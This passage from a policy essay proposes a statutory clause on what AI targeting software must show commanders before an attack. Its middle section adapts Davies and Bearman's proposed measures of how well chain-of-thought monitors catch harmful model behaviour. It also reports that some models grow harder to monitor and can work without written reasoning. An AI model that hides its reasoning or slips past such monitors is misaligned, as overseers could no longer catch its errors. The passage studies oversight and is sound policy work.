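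Two of the bills come close to requiring such a test. According to Just Security, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would allow waivers of its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. Schiff's bill provides that testing "may include" how operators respond, whether they have enough time, and whether they can reject recommendations. Changing "may" to "shall" would probably help commanders more than the bill's clause on explainability.

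### Disclosures from AI developers as a model

Davies and Bearman propose that the leading AI companies regularly publish measures of how well people and software can monitor their models' reasoning. They started with 21 possible measures, scored each on criteria such as how informative it was and how easily outsiders could verify it, and kept five. These are meant to help catch dangerous behaviour by AI models, so applying them to targeting takes some adaptation:

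| Measure | What the developer would disclose | A possible equivalent for the depot software |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Cleared inspectors can read the raw reasoning and rerun nominations |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Whether a supervisor can follow the explanation in the time available |
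| Faithfulness | Results from several tests that look for different failures | How often the displayed text names the decisive evidence |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Share of wrong nominations that supervisors approve |
| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the reasoning than without it | How many more errors supervisors catch with the explanation than without it |

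The last measure is especially useful for targeting. Davies and Bearman would test monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. The Pentagon could run a similar test on supervisors, giving them only the original evidence, only the explanation, or both. If supervisors caught the most errors with the evidence alone, the explanation would be making their oversight worse, even if it accurately described the system's reasoning.

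Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test open so that developers can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to game the test. This suits a statute too, because Congress may not revisit a clause for years. The law could name what to measure and let an independent testing office choose the method, since suppliers would have an incentive to pick the test on which their product scored best.

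The proposal seems practical, at least for the companies. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers reports all five measures, but each has been reported by at least one of them. METR has also examined raw reasoning from companies' internal models under agreed terms, which suggests that suppliers could give military inspectors similar access.

Disclosure may not be enough on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that the risk to a company's reputation may not be a sufficient incentive. That risk would be an even weaker incentive for the Pentagon, which could classify a bad result, so a military disclosure duty would need a penalty.

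The same example is a reason not to rely too heavily on written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any, and Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models. A statute based on reasoning traces could soon be out of date, but rules on sources, dates and error detection would still work with a model that wrote no reasoning.

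### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these duties. It is an illustration and leaves out definitions that a real statute would need.

> **Information for people who approve attacks**
>
> (a) *Coverage.* This section applies to software that uses artificial intelligence to propose, rank or select people or objects for attack, whether or not it is part of a weapon.
>
> (b) *Display.* Before a person approves an attack, the software shall show that person:
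>
> (1) the source and collection date of any decisive evidence, meaning evidence such that the software would not have recommended the target without it and anything derived from it;
>
> (2) the date a person last checked the decisive evidence against newer evidence from a different source, or "never";
>
> (3) for a fixed target, the latest full image, beside one from around the date of the decisive evidence; and
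>
> (4) the number of relevant items hidden from that person, and the name of someone who has read them and can stop the attack.
>
> (c) *Generated text.* An explanation written by a language model does not by itself satisfy subsection (b).
>
> (d) *Testing.* Before first use, after each significant update and at least once a year, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation shall measure how many wrong and right nominations trained supervisors reject, with and without the display. The Director shall also measure how often any generated explanation names the decisive evidence, and shall report all results to the congressional defense committees.
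>
> (e) *Urgent cases.* A commander may approve an attack without the display if waiting would allow a moving target to escape or expose people to imminent attack. The commander shall record the reason within 24 hours. Before anyone activates an automatic defence against incoming weapons, its operator shall receive a list of known causes of false alarms.
>
> (f) *Failure.* If supervisors do not catch more wrong nominations with the display than without it, the Secretary shall suspend the software's recommendations for that type of target until a new test shows that they do.
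>
> (g) *Records.* The Department shall keep the evidence, the display and a log of each person's actions for ten years.

### Applying the clause to the depot

If the software recommends only buildings that score at least 70%, it would not have recommended the depot without the database entry. Paragraph (b)(1) would therefore require the screen to show the entry and its source, rather than only text about trucks. Under paragraph (b)(2), the screen would also show that nobody had checked the entry for nine years.

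The first two paragraphs alone would not reveal the clinic. The software would have recommended the depot even without yesterday's satellite image, so the image doesn't count as decisive evidence and the software could leave it out. But the image shows the queue, the awning and the new wall. Paragraph (b)(3) requires the software to show the commander the whole image, next to an old one without the wall or the street entrance. If the law required software to show only what influenced its recommendation, the commander would not have seen the best evidence against that recommendation.

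Paragraph (b)(2) also has to define a check carefully. Staff kept revalidating the Minab site, so a "last validated" date alone might have looked reassuringly recent. The clause therefore counts as a check only a comparison with newer evidence from a different source, although a careless reviewer could still do this badly.

Duplicate records would be harder to deal with. If the depot entry were stored twice, like the informant's report filed under two numbers, removing either copy might not change the result. Neither copy would then count as decisive, and the screen could omit both. The clause should therefore require the software to show the items that contributed most whenever no single item decides the result.

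Even with the right images, the commander might mistake the queue for soldiers collecting supplies. The clause can't prevent every such error, but the annual test would show how often supervisors make them. The test should include buildings that have changed use, since one with only tanks and launchers would not show whether supervisors could recognise a clinic.

### Objections

Military officers may object that the display would slow attacks, but the software can do most of the extra work before a nomination reaches anyone. If a nomination uses 30 items of evidence and each rerun takes two seconds, checking the items one at a time takes a minute. Models that give varying answers would need several runs per item, but these can be split across many computers. The commander would need to read a few dates and compare two images.

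The larger delay would come from checking what people find. A commander who sees a queue outside an ammunition depot will probably want another satellite pass. The urgent exception covers strikes that can't be delayed. Commanders could overuse it, but they have to record a reason each time, and Congress could ask why a headquarters had used it for hundreds of warehouses.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing test results than to showing supervisors the evidence. Under the clause, the information goes to people approving attacks, and paragraph (b)(4) lets the Pentagon hide individual sources from them as long as someone with the power to stop the attack has read those sources. Test results are more sensitive, because an enemy who knew that supervisors rarely recognised disguised launchers would disguise more of them. The Pentagon could give the figures to congressional committees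 in secret and publish only the date of each test and whether the software passed.

The time needed for testing is easier to estimate. Suppose 40 supervisors each review 20 nominations with the display and 20 without it, at 15 minutes each. The reviews would take 400 hours, or a working week for ten people. Assembling realistic files with known answers would take much longer, particularly for buildings that had changed use, but testers could reuse some files if they kept them secret from suppliers and supervisors.

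The testing office may be unable to do even this. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's bill would give it more AI systems to test. Without enough staff, the office would delay useful software or approve it after a superficial check. Congress would need to fund the tests in the same law that required them.

The clause's exceptions for moving targets and imminent attacks help answer the objection that China or Russia would not accept similar rules and could strike faster. Speed could matter in the first hours of a war, but missiles that hit clinics do nothing to weaken the enemy. The Senate committee evidently saw no contradiction between rules and rapid adoption, since in the same bill it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

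Commercial rivalry is a separate problem, because a supplier may worry that it will lose a contract if it reports honest test results and a competitor reports nothing. Davies and Bearman describe a similar problem among AI developers, who may each hesitate to pay for keeping their models easy to monitor unless the others do too. The Pentagon is in a good position to solve this because it can put the same requirement in every contract and have the same office run the tests.
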